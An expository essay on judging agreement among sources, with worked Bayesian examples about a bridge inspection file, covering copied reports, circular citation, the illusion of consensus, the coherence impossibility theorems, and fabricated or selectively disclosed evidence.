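A one-in-a-hundred chance that the documents share an original is enough to lower confidence from near-certainty to 0.24. Ten independent reports are powerful evidence because the probability that ten sources would all raise a false alarm about the same sound bridge is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if d, the chance of a shared original, is 0.001, the probability of one false alarm that the other nine documents copy is 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. That is about 2,000 times as likely as ten separate mistakes. So if the bridge is sound, the documents almost certainly agree because of copying, and the reader has to compare the hypothesis of a failure with that of a copied false alarm.

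The last column of the table shows that the agreement is also evidence of copying. These sources miss four failures in ten, so even if the bridge had failed, ten of them working separately would all report the failure only about six times in a thousand, whereas copies of a single report always agree. A reader who initially thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the documents had a single original should raise that estimate to 42%.

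So past a certain point, further agreement from mediocre sources lowers the credence, because it mainly shows that they weren't working separately. With d still at 0.001, six agreeing reports give a credence of 0.90, ten give 0.64 and twenty give only 0.14. (These figures assume that the file contains every source's answer and that d is the same for large and small files.) Beyond that point, evidence about how the documents came to exist is much more useful than further agreement. If visitor records from the bridge reduced d from 0.001 to 0.0001, the credence for ten reports would rise from 0.64 to 0.94.

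The documents in a real file are rarely all copies or all independent. Ten documents might fall into three groups, each with its own inspector. If the reader knows this and the inspectors worked separately, the right figure is 0.587, the one for three reports. If the grouping is uncertain, the reader can calculate the probability of the ten reports under each possible grouping and average the results, weighting each by the probability of that grouping. Groupings with few origins will have an outsized influence on the average, for the same reason that a small d did.

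### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, a claim returns to the person who first made it and looks like confirmation. For example, an engineer writes online that a bridge failed, and a newspaper repeats the claim without naming the engineer. The engineer then cites the newspaper as a second source. A reader who counts references finds two documents that support each other, although only the engineer's post could have come from an inspection.

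Sometimes there is no inspection at all. A memo may cite an article, the article a database entry, and the entry the memo. Philosophers have long debated a similar circle among beliefs. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that someone who defends C by B, B by A, and then A by C has given no support to C, the claim in doubt. BonJour answered that justification belongs to a whole system of beliefs, so it doesn't have to pass from one belief to the next. Even if that answer works for beliefs, a citation states where information came from. If every chain of citations leads back into the file, the citations have not identified anyone who examined the bridge.

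Many publications can rely on a single source. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 survey by Harvey and colleagues of 45 blogs that rejected climate science, 80% of which cited the same source, a blog called Polar Bear Science. Someone who visited a dozen of them could easily have thought that a dozen writers had looked into the condition of polar bears. The survey shows that the blogs depended on one source. Their citations would also be circular if that source had then cited them as support.

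To find circular citations, a reader can trace each citation back to the earliest document and ask how its author knew. Publication dates help, because an article can't confirm a later post that used it as a source. But the reader has to check the dates and citations, like a letterhead, against something outside the file.

### How people treat repeated sources

People often fail to distinguish one source repeated several times from several sources. Yousif, Aboody and Keil first reported this effect in *Any consensus will do* and named it the illusion of consensus in a fuller 2019 paper. In one experiment from the 2019 paper, participants read news articles about a claim, such as that a new tax policy would help the economy grow. Some read articles that each cited a different expert, while others read articles that all cited the same one. Both groups became about equally confident in the claim,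 and more confident than people who saw no consensus. This happened even when participants had just said that agreement among separate sources is more believable.

Part of this may be reasonable, because the articles didn't rule out that four experts with different names had all read the same government forecast. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, tested this explanation in three experiments and found the illusion when it was unclear whether the primary sources were independent. Independent sources became more persuasive than a repeated one only when the materials strongly emphasized their independence. According to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus* (2022), the illusion shrank when participants learned that the sources had used different methods. In one of the experiments, 200 people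 saw invented Twitter posts predicting the result of an election in a fictional country, and some of the posts made clear that the pollsters had worked separately with different data.

Even so, the typical person seems to give independence little weight. Alister and colleagues (2025) showed participants mock social media posts about various claims, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged. On average, participants found different experts slightly more convincing than one repeated expert, but this difference came from the 23% who consistently preferred independent sources.

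Most of these experiments used only three or four sources, so Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues tested longer runs of posts in two experiments on genetically modified crops. In the first, 132 people saw one post for the crops and one against, then three batches of three posts in favor. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 at the start and after each batch. For 65 people, every post cited a new expert at a new institution. For the other 67, the favorable posts all cited the same expert, in different words and from different news outlets. Agreement rose by a similar amount in both groups after the first batch, then kept rising in the group that saw new experts and leveled off in the other. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts against the crops, found the same pattern with stronger statistical support.

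So people do respond to independence, but slowly. The first three repetitions of one expert raised confidence about as much as three new experts did, although by Goldman's reasoning an expert's opinion should count once however many outlets print it. Confidence may also have leveled off for reasons other than a judgment about sources. In earlier research, repeating trivia statements made them seem truer, but the effect faded after about five to ten exposures, and other studies suggest that heavy repetition can make people suspicious. The researchers excluded participants who failed memory checks on the experts' names, so those who remained had probably noticed more about the sources than most social media users would. Both experiments concerned a single topic on which few people have strong opinions.

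When participants in these studies explain their answers, many who saw the same expert cited several times say that an expert cited so often must be especially credible. This is Coady's argument about the weather forecaster, and it is sound if the outlets chose the expert for a good record. If they took the name from each other's articles, the number of citations shows only how widely the first article was copied.

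## Why the more coherent set is not always the more probable one

Philosophers call coherence truth-conducive if a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things equal. Two theorems, published in 2003 and 2005, show that coherence is not truth-conducive in general, however one measures it. A reader with two files of reports, all from credible and independent sources, therefore can't assume that the file that fits together better is more likely to be true.

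### Does adding detail make a story less probable?

In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that coherence is not truth-conducive. We can often make a set of claims more coherent by adding one that explains the others, but each addition is another claim that could be false. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with an animal called Tweety. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit badly, since most birds fly. Then Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both can be true. The set is now more coherent, but Tweety can't be more likely to be a penguin than to be a flightless bird, because every penguin is a flightless bird.

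Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied in 2002 that this compares the wrong probabilities. The reader has received the reports, and the reports are evidence. With A1, A2 and A3 for the three claims and E1, E2 and E3 for the reports, the reader should compare

P(A1, A2 | E1, E2) with P(A1, A2, A3 | E1, E2, E3)

The larger set can be the more probable one. Suppose Tweety is one of 100 animals in a zoo: 46 birds that fly, 3 penguins, 1 ostrich and 50 mammals that cannot fly. Each of the three people makes their report with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, independently of the others. Each report that is false of an animal therefore reduces that animal's relative weight to a third. Flying birds and mammals each conflict with one of the first two reports and with Rick's, while the ostrich conflicts only with Rick's.

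two claims, two reports: 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 1/3) = 0.11
three claims, three reports: 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01 × 1/3 + 0.96 × 1/9) = 0.21

The longer story started out less probable, at 0.03 against 0.04, but it ends up better supported because Rick's report is new evidence.

Klein and Warfield were still right that adding detail makes a story less probable when the evidence stays the same. A further detail makes a story more credible only if it comes with further evidence. Given all three reports, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird of some kind is 0.24, which is higher than the 0.21 for the more detailed story. People often get this wrong. Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, discuss a well-known experiment in which participants read a short description of a woman named Linda. More than 80% mistakenly ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active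 in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". Meijs and Douven suggest that people make this mistake because they let the fit between the two descriptions influence their probabilities.

### Two measures of coherence

In 1999, Tomoji Shogenji proposed measuring coherence by comparing how often claims are true together with how often they would be if they were unrelated:

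Shogenji's ratio = P(A, B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Unrelated claims score 1. Claims that tend to be true together score more, and claims that tend to exclude each other score less. Olsson and D. H. Glass separately described another measure in 2002. It asks, of the cases in which at least one claim is true, in what share they are all true:

overlap = P(A, B) / P(A or B)

Both measures extend to larger sets in the obvious way. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, compares them using the example of witnesses to a crime. The figures below assume ten equally likely suspects.

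| Reports by two witnesses | Joint probability | Shogenji's ratio | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: "Steve did it" | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Both: "Steve, Martin or David did it" | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| "Steve, Martin or David did it" and "Steve, John or James did it" | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Joint probability alone would be a poor measure of coherence, because it scores two witnesses who both name Steve no higher than two whose lists share only Steve. The overlap measure gives every case of complete agreement the same score, while Shogenji's ratio is higher when witnesses agree on something specific. Olsson describes overlap as measuring how well reports agree, and Shogenji's ratio as measuring how striking their agreement is.

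Each measure has odd consequences. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) explains that overlap can never rise when a claim joins a set, so it can't increase even when the new claim explains the others. In the zoo example, Rick's claim lowers the overlap from 0.04 to 0.03 but raises Shogenji's ratio from 0.15 to 3.7. Shogenji's ratio, however, grows very quickly with repetition. If the probability of a failure is 0.05, ten documents that all claim the bridge failed score 20^9, or 512 billion, whether ten inspectors wrote them or nine are photocopies of the first.

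Philosophers have proposed many other measures but have not agreed on one. Several of these average the support between all the parts of a set. The disagreement doesn't affect the theorems, which both cover any measure calculated only from the probabilities of the claims.

### Bovens and Hartmann's theorem

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider n independent, equally reliable sources that each report a different claim. They define reliability as r = 1 − x, where x is the probability that a source makes its report if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true. This makes x the inverse of the likelihood ratio. A worthless source has a reliability of 0, a source that never reports a falsehood has 1, and the bridge source, with a likelihood ratio of 3, has 2/3.

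They then sort the possibilities by how many of the claims are false. Let a0 be the probability, before any reports, that all the claims are true, a1 the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Every false claim makes it less likely that the reader would have received the full set of reports, by a factor of x. Bayes' rule therefore gives

P(all claims true | all n reports) = a0 / (a0 + a1·x + a2·x² + … + an·xⁿ)

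The zoo calculation used this formula with x = 1/3. Bovens and Hartmann apply it to two pairs of claims:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 | Credence at reliability 0.9 | Credence at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Pair 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

For Pair 1 at reliability 0.9, for example, x is 0.1 and the credence is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.07 + 0.001) = 0.74.

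Pair 1 deserves less belief than Pair 2 when the sources have reliability 0.9, and more when they have reliability 0.5. A measure of coherence must rank the pairs the same way in both columns, because the claims and their probabilities are the same and only the sources' reliability differs. Whichever pair it ranks as more coherent therefore deserves less belief in one of the columns.

For pairs, it is fair to object that Pair 1 was twice as probable as Pair 2 to begin with. If two pairs have the same a0, their a1 and a2 add up to the same total, so they can differ only in how they divide it. The pair with the smaller a1 then deserves more belief at every reliability between 0 and 1. It also has the larger overlap, because overlap is a0 / (a0 + a1). Overlap is therefore truth-conducive for pairs that start out equally probable.

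A set of three claims can divide the remaining probability in more ways, and the reversal returns even when the starting probabilities are equal:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 | Credence at reliability 0.9 | Credence at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Triple 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The order changes at a reliability of 0.8. Very good sources very rarely make two mistakes, so the main risk is that exactly one claim is false, which is less likely in Triple 2. With poorer sources, two mistakes become a real possibility, and Triple 2 had a 0.70 chance of containing exactly two false claims.

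Triple 1 is more coherent on both measures. Its overlap is 0.11, compared with 0.05 for Triple 2. If the three claims within each triple are equally probable, Shogenji's ratio is 2.2 for Triple 1 and 0.69 for Triple 2, so the claims in Triple 2 are true together less often than unrelated claims would be. Yet a reader whose sources have a reliability of 0.9 should believe Triple 2 more.

Bovens and Hartmann conclude that four plausible assumptions can't all be true: that coherence belongs to whole sets, that it depends only on the probabilities of their claims, that any two sets can be ranked by it, and that the more coherent set deserves more belief, other things equal. They would give up the third. Olsson objects that a measure could instead give the problematic sets equal scores, and Meijs and Douven recommend this to defenders of coherence. Both proposals avoid the contradiction, but neither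 helps a reader choose between Triple 1 and Triple 2, because that requires knowing how reliable the sources are.

### Olsson's theorem

Olsson's proof concerns a simpler situation, in which two independent witnesses make the same claim. Let h be the probability of the claim before they speak. Each witness is perfectly reliable with probability s, and otherwise guesses, making the claim with probability h whether or not it is true. When both make it, its probability becomes

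(h + s(1 − h))² / (h + s²(1 − h))

For a fixed s, this is high when the claim was very improbable, falls to a minimum at h = s / (1 + s), and then rises again. Two people who are guessing will rarely both choose the same improbable claim, so agreement on one suggests that they know something. A claim that was probable from the start needs less support from agreement. Claims in between do worst because agreement on them is weaker evidence than agreement on an improbable claim, and they start out less likely to be true than a probable one.

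Because the minimum moves as s changes, Olsson can reverse the order of two claims. Suppose two witnesses agree that a bridge failed its inspection (which had a probability of 0.05), and two others agree that a lane was closed (0.2).

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Agreed claim | Credence in the claim | Credence that a given witness is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | bridge failed | 0.07 | 0.012 |
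| 0.01 | lane closed | 0.22 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | bridge failed | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | lane closed | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The closed lane is the more credible claim if the witnesses are almost certainly guessing, but the failed inspection is more credible if each witness has an even chance of being reliable. Shogenji's ratio for a pair of identical claims is 1/h, where h is the claim's prior probability, so it is 20 for the failure and 5 for the lane however reliable the witnesses are. Olsson proves that every measure has this problem unless it gives all pairs of identical claims the same score.

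Overlap gives them all the same score, 1, so the theorem does not rule it out. But a reader can't use that score to decide how much to believe witnesses who agree. Meijs and Douven think coherentists can accept this, since people have no clear sense that one pair of identical claims is more coherent than another. They may be right about how people use the word "coherent", but the credences in the table range from 0.07 to 0.96, and a reader can't work out which one applies just from how well the reports fit together.

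### What "other things equal" should mean

Many replies to the theorems concern what we should hold equal when comparing two sets. Olsson holds only the reliability of the sources equal, while Bovens and Hartmann also require the same starting probability for each set as a whole. Meijs and Douven show that this added requirement can give strange results. They compare three unrelated claims (this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, today is Thursday) with three about a bird (it is black, it is a crow, it has a lifelong mate), and give both sets the same starting probability. The claims about the bird plainly fit together better, yet at some levels of source reliability the unrelated claims deserve more belief.

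Meijs and Douven suggest holding the probabilities of individual claims equal instead. A set would then become more coherent as its claims became more likely to be true together, which is roughly what people mean by coherence. They knew of no clear counterexample to this proposal, but they had no general proof of it either.

Their own appendix compares two triples of claims, in which each claim has a probability of about 0.1. In the first triple, two claims are nearly always true together and the third almost excludes them. The claims in the second are practically unrelated. Five measures that average over the parts of a set score the first triple higher, even though its claims are less likely to be true together (0.0004 against 0.001). A high average can hide one claim that the rest of the file nearly rules out. Meijs and Douven present this as a problem for claims considered without any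 reports, but Bovens and Hartmann's formula also makes the first triple less probable when the claims are reported, at every reliability. Shogenji's ratio and the simple overlap measure both rank the two triples correctly.

Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, holds more things equal and gets a positive result. By Bayes' rule,

P(claims | reports) = P(claims) × P(reports | claims) / P(reports)

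Schupbach compares sets with equally reliable sources, which makes P(reports | claims) the same for sets of the same size. He also requires P(reports) to be the same, so the final credence depends only on P(claims). His last condition, taken from Shogenji, is that the claims' individual probabilities have the same product in both sets. That product is the denominator of Shogenji's ratio, so the ratio also depends only on P(claims). The set with the higher ratio is then always more probable.

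The argument is valid, but its conditions are very restrictive. Independent sources are more likely to report two claims if those claims tend to be true together. So if the two claims within each pair are equally probable, two pairs can meet all of Schupbach's conditions only if they are equally coherent, leaving no difference in coherence to compare. Stefan Schubert argued that the conditions could never all be met at once. Schupbach (2015), in *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions*, rejected that proof as fallacious, and pairs of unequally probable claims can meet the conditions while differing in coherence. But two real files will almost never do so. Schubert also warned that with enough conditions, coherence becomes truth-conducive by definition.

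Huemer's objection to conditional independence applies to these theorems too, and in later work he also questions whether coherence depends only on the contents of reports. Greg Wheeler objects to the independence assumption because, in the witness models, it makes each report depend only on whether its own claim is true, which he thinks represents few of the ways evidence can be connected. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defends the assumption because it has proved useful in many fields.

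Wheeler is surely right that much real evidence has a more complicated structure. An inspector's log and a repair invoice may both depend on the same engineer's decision. But a reader then has to know how the documents are connected before judging how strongly their agreement supports what they say.

### How good a guide is coherence?

The theorems prove that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. Staffan Angere investigated this with computer simulations, which *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* summarizes. For almost every established measure of coherence, the more coherent of two sets was usually also the more probable, though some measures did better than others. So coherence can be a useful but fallible rule of thumb.

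Hartmann and Trpin defend a stronger version of this view, that coherence is probably our best guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence. They also propose a new measure, which divides a set's overlap by the overlap it would have if its claims were unrelated but individually just as probable. In one of their examples, two independent witnesses report that Mr. A and Ms. B both attended a party. In one version, both are fond of parties but Ms. B tends to avoid Mr. A. In the other, neither goes out much, but Ms. B enjoys his company. Hartmann and Trpin think the reports fit together better in the second version. On their figures, the simple overlap is 0.55 in the first version and only 0.26 in the second. The new measure reverses this order, giving 0.93 for the first and 4.2 for the second.

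Their judgment about fit seems right. But if the two witnesses each have a likelihood ratio of 3, a reader should be 78% confident that both guests attended if Ms. B avoids Mr. A, and only 27% confident if she likes him. The first figure is higher because the guests in that case are fond of parties and were already likely to attend, which matters far more than the tension between them. A reader therefore has to consider how probable an account was before anyone reported it.

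In Hartmann and Trpin's tests, their new measure tracked the truth better than the alternatives. *Tracking the truth by selecting good data* (2026) used a different task, in which simulated agents received noisy signals about a set of facts and used coherence to decide which signals to believe. When there was little noise, the simple overlap measure worked best of those tested. As the signals got worse, all the measures led agents further from the truth. The best measure may therefore depend on the task, and coherence seems to help least when the sources are poor, which is when a reader would most want to rely on it.

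Coherence might also be evidence about the sources. Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, call a measure reliability-conducive if a higher score means that the sources are more likely to be reliable. Shogenji's ratio has this property in some simple cases, including the bridge and lane example. The last column of that table is higher for the failed inspection at both values of s, even though the order of the credences in the claims changes. Two guessers are less likely to agree on a rarer claim, so agreement on it is better evidence that the witnesses are not guessing.

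Schubert later proved that no measure has this property in general. Schippers (2014), in *Coherence, striking agreement, and reliability*, also argues for separating the effect of coherence from that of specificity. This seems right for the bridge and the lane, since the witnesses agree completely in both cases and the cases differ only in how improbable the claim was. The size of the effect depends on how reliable the reader already thinks the witnesses are. If each has a 1% chance of being reliable, agreement on the failed inspection raises that only to 1.2%.

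### Comparing two files

A reader can still use coherence safely when two files have the same number of claims, are equally probable at the start and come from equally good independent sources. Suppose each file contains an inspection log, an invoice for steel and a letter about a closed lane. Each file has a 0.05 prior probability of being entirely true, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the claims in one file must all be true or all be false, the reader's credence in that whole file should be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/27), or 0.59. If the claims in the other file are unrelated and equally probable individually, it should be 0.26. The difference arises because the connected file is false only if all three sources are wrong, while a single error is enough to make the unconnected file false.

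This reasoning works at every level of reliability if the better-connected file is less likely to contain exactly one false claim and also less likely to contain one or two. Triples 1 and 2 don't meet that condition, because Triple 1 is more likely than Triple 2 to contain exactly one false claim (0.30 against 0.20) but less likely to contain one or two (0.40 against 0.90). In such cases the reader needs an estimate of how reliable the sources are.

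Often the reader doesn't need to know whether every claim in a file is true. Someone deciding whether to close a bridge wants to know whether it failed, and may not care if the invoice has the wrong date. Lydia McGrew recommends asking how well the evidence works together to support a particular hypothesis, instead of how well the contents of the reports fit one another. If the reports together make the hypothesis more probable and each contributes to the increase, they confirm it. This is close to true by definition, but it points to the right quantity, the likelihood ratio of all the reports taken together. McGrew's approach also avoids penalizing a file for containing more detail. In the zoo example, Rick's report raised the probability that Tweety was a flightless bird from 0.11 to 0.24, even though it added a claim that might have been false.

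Readers can also treat a loss of coherence as a warning that something has gone wrong. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin (2025) simulated agents who did this when new evidence fitted badly with what they already had. This policy could make the agents' beliefs more accurate when the evidence contained random errors, which tend to conflict with one another and with the truth. It tended to mislead them when the evidence was systematically biased, because biased reports can fit together very well. An agent who has already accepted several biased reports may then distrust an accurate one because it doesn't fit.

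## Allowing for a single author who wanted the documents to agree

Even if nine of the ten documents about the bridge are copies, the tenth may record a real inspection. But anyone who wants readers to believe the bridge failed can write all ten documents without inspecting it, or collect genuine ones and leave out those that disagree. The reader therefore has to compare how likely this much agreement is if the bridge failed with how likely it is if one party wrote or chose the documents.

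Honest records usually have gaps and inconsistencies because pages go missing, people misremember dates, and some inspectors overlook a fault that others find. If ten sources like the one in the example separately examined a bridge that had failed, on average only six would report the failure. An author who wants agreement can fill the gaps and make the other four report it too.

*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), an article about proof in court, makes the same point as Lewis about two eyewitnesses who tell the same unusual story. The point holds for two liars who never met, but if one person wrote both statements, the unusual details match because that person used them twice.

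### How a small chance of fabrication changes the credence

Let f be the probability, before anyone reads the file, that one party would produce unanimous documents whether or not the bridge failed. Otherwise the sources are honest and independent, with the usual chances of reporting a failure: 0.6 if the bridge failed and 0.2 if it passed. If E is the event that all n documents report a failure, then

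P(E | A) = f + (1 − f) × 0.6^n
P(E | not-A) = f + (1 − f) × 0.2^n

With f at 0.01 and three documents, these probabilities are 0.224 and 0.0179. The likelihood ratio is 12.5, and the credence is 12.5 / (12.5 + 19), or 0.40.

| Unanimous reports | Likelihood ratio | Credence that the bridge failed | Chance of a single author, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
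| 5 | 8.4 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1.004 | 0.05 | 0.9998 |

The credence peaks at three reports. The chance that three honest sources would all raise a false alarm about a sound bridge is 0.008, which is less than the 0.01 chance of a fabricated file. With more reports, the probability of a unanimous file about a sound bridge stays close to 0.01. But if the bridge failed, each added report multiplies the chance that honest sources all say so by 0.6. The likelihood ratio therefore falls toward 1, and the credence falls toward its starting value of 0.05. Innocent copying never brought the credence below 0.136, because the documents still contained one real report.

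This curve depends on several assumptions, and changing them can change it a great deal. The first is that honest sources miss some failures. If they always reported a real failure, a reader should expect unanimity when the bridge had failed, and the credence would rise to 0.84 and stay there.

The calculation also assumes that the author is equally likely to fabricate the file whether the bridge failed or passed. But someone who wants to condemn the bridge might not need to forge anything if it really failed. If they would fabricate the file only when the bridge passed, ten unanimous reports lower the credence in failure to 0.03, so the reports are evidence that the bridge passed.

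Finally, this author produces only unanimous files, so any disagreement rules the author out. If seven of the ten sources report a failure and three don't, the credence is 0.93, compared with 0.08 when all ten report one. An author who knew this could add a dissenter, so some disagreement is reassuring only if a forger would have been unlikely to include it. If half of the fabricated files contained exactly one dissenter, nine reports out of ten would justify a credence of only 0.32, instead of 0.998.

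### Roman pots, police line-ups and the Sanhedrin

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same rise and fall in several other settings. In their simplest case, a Roman pot dug up in Britain is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from workshops whose methods make the test read "British" 90% of the time wherever the clay is from. The first five positive results make a British origin more probable. Further positives make it increasingly likely that the pot came from one of these workshops, so the probability of a British origin drifts back to 0.5.

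Gunn and colleagues model a police line-up using error rates from experiments in which people watched a staged crime. Witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses still chose someone, so with six people in the line an innocent suspect would be picked about 13% of the time. Gunn and colleagues then assume that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt peaks at about 0.94 after three unanimous witnesses and falls as more agree. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten who agree are still weaker evidence than three.

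The bias need not be deliberate. The suspect may look different from everyone else in the line-up, or the witnesses may have seen the suspect somewhere before. Anything that makes all the reports agree regardless of the truth affects the calculation in the same way a forger would.

Gunn and colleagues connect this result with the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried capital cases with 23 judges. According to the Talmud, the court acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. On the line-up figures, 23 unanimous witnesses would make guilt barely more likely than innocence. However, the Talmud's reason is that the court must postpone sentence in the hope of finding new points for the defense, so the rule is as much about leaving time for argument as about suspicious agreement.

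A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, objects that the study contains no data from actual line-ups. One commenter notes that if the culprit has blond hair and only one of two suspects does, a hundred witnesses should agree. Both criticisms are fair, because the 1% and 90% are assumptions and unanimity is suspicious only where honest witnesses would sometimes differ. The model shows how much a small risk of bias would matter, but it doesn't measure how common biased line-ups are.

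Another of Gunn's examples has no peak. A common test of whether a number is prime always passes primes, and it passes other numbers at most a quarter of the time. Repeating the test reduces the risk of error, but repeating it on the same computer can't remove the risk that a memory error could make the program pass every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of such an error at about 2.6 × 10^−13 after a month without a restart, more than 2^80 times the 2^−128 risk that cryptographers aim for.

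For a panel of AI models, a reader can measure something similar to f. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes giving a panel of AI judges claims known to be false and counting how often they all accept one. Dividing this rate by the rate expected from independent judges shows how much more likely a unanimous mistake is than it would be if the judges erred independently. The difference can be very large. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong about five times in 100 million. This rises to about five times in 10,000 with a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden scores that determine whether each adviser is right, and to 1.5 times in 100 with a correlation of 0.5.

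Readers of a file about a bridge rarely have known forgeries to test themselves on, so their f is an informed guess. It should depend on who would gain from a false report and how easily they could produce one. Because the result is so sensitive to f, it is sensible to try several values.

### Selecting documents that agree

Someone who wants agreement doesn't have to forge anything. Imagine that 30 independent sources examined the bridge, 10 of them reported a failure, and the reader sees only those 10. If they were the whole of the evidence, the credence would be 0.9997. But the other 20 sources are evidence too. If a source's silence means that it did not report a failure, the chance of silence is 0.4 if the bridge failed and 0.8 if it passed. Each silent source therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and the ratio for all 30 sources is

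3^10 × (1/2)^20 = 59,049 / 1,048,576 = 0.056

The full evidence lowers the credence that the bridge failed from 0.05 to about 0.003. About 18 of the 30 sources should have reported a failure if the bridge had failed, and about 6 if it had not. The actual number, 10, is closer to 6. At least 12 sources would have had to report a failure for the evidence to raise the credence.

The right credence depends heavily on why the other sources were silent. If each source had a 50% chance of answering regardless of what it found, 10 reports and 20 silences would give a credence of 0.95. A reader should therefore find out whether the silent sources looked at the bridge and whether they would have reported a failure.

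A search can hide the silent sources even when no one intends to deceive. A search for "bridge failed inspection" returns the documents that match it, and a log recording a routine pass may not. Suppose the search shows ten reports of failure whenever there are at least ten to find. If 30 sources examined the bridge, a sound bridge would yield ten such reports only 6% of the time, so finding ten gives a credence of 0.46. If 100 sources examined it, even a sound bridge would yield ten more than 99% of the time, so finding ten leaves the credence at 0.05. A model answering from these ten documents needs the number and contents of the documents the search left out.

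The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the website Read the Sequences, illustrates the problem with a coin that is equally likely to favor heads or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker decided to report on those three flips before tossing the coin, the probability that it favors heads is 0.89. If the speaker names every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 0.06. If the speaker would name three heads picked at random whenever there were at least three, it is 0.59. The announcement is true in all three cases, so the listener cannot work out the probability from its truth alone.

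Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, explain that a person can ignore how someone chose what to disclose if, and only if, the disclosure was equally likely in every situation in which it would have been true. They show that this rarely holds. In one example, a jailer who is going to execute two of three prisoners, a, b and c, tells a that b will die. Prisoner a's own risk is still 2/3 if the jailer would choose at random between naming b and c when a is the one spared. Prisoner a may think the risk has fallen to 1/2, since only a or c can now be spared, but the jailer was certain to name b if c is spared and had only a 1/2 chance of naming b if a is spared.

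The condition also fails for the bridge if whoever compiled the file would have included any other reports of failure that existed. Seeing only ten is then a sign that most of the 30 sources did not report a failure.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modeled how the tobacco industry shared research selectively. In 1954 its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet emphasizing findings that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. In the model, scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. They share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers begin by doubting the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that happen to favor the old one.

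Under many settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. Nobody had faked a result or done bad research. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that a propagandist doesn't need fraud to mislead policy makers, and that fraud is riskier and often less effective than selecting results. The policy makers in their model used Bayes' rule, but they treated the propagandist's results as if nobody had selected them, and sometimes counted the same result twice.

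A reader can take this suspicion too far. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument just because an opponent selected it. Someone who already knows the best evidence on the other side has no reason to suspect that more is being withheld, and should give the selected facts their ordinary weight. Selected evidence is most likely to mislead a reader who is new to a question and has heard from only one side, as is often the case for a model opening a file.

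### Documents that vouch for one another

A file may include a note stating that the ten inspectors never met, or a certificate that all the reports are authentic. If one person could have written all the reports, that person could also have written the note or the certificate. The value of either as evidence depends on how often it appears in honest files compared with fabricated ones.

A note saying that the inspectors have never met adds nothing if honest and fabricated files contain it equally often. With three reports and f at 0.01, the credence then stays at 0.40. But honest inspectors seldom think to record that they have never met, while a forger who expects the question has good reason to answer it. If 30% of honest files and 90% of fabricated ones contain the note, finding it lowers the credence to 0.25. The same comparison applies to a second document that vouches for the first.

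Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, imagines an island of knights, who always answer correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" Both knights and knaves will say yes. If the three types were equally likely at first, a yes raises the probability that the stranger is a knight from 0.33 to 0.40 and the probability that he is a knave by the same amount, so the chance that his next answer will be right is still one half.

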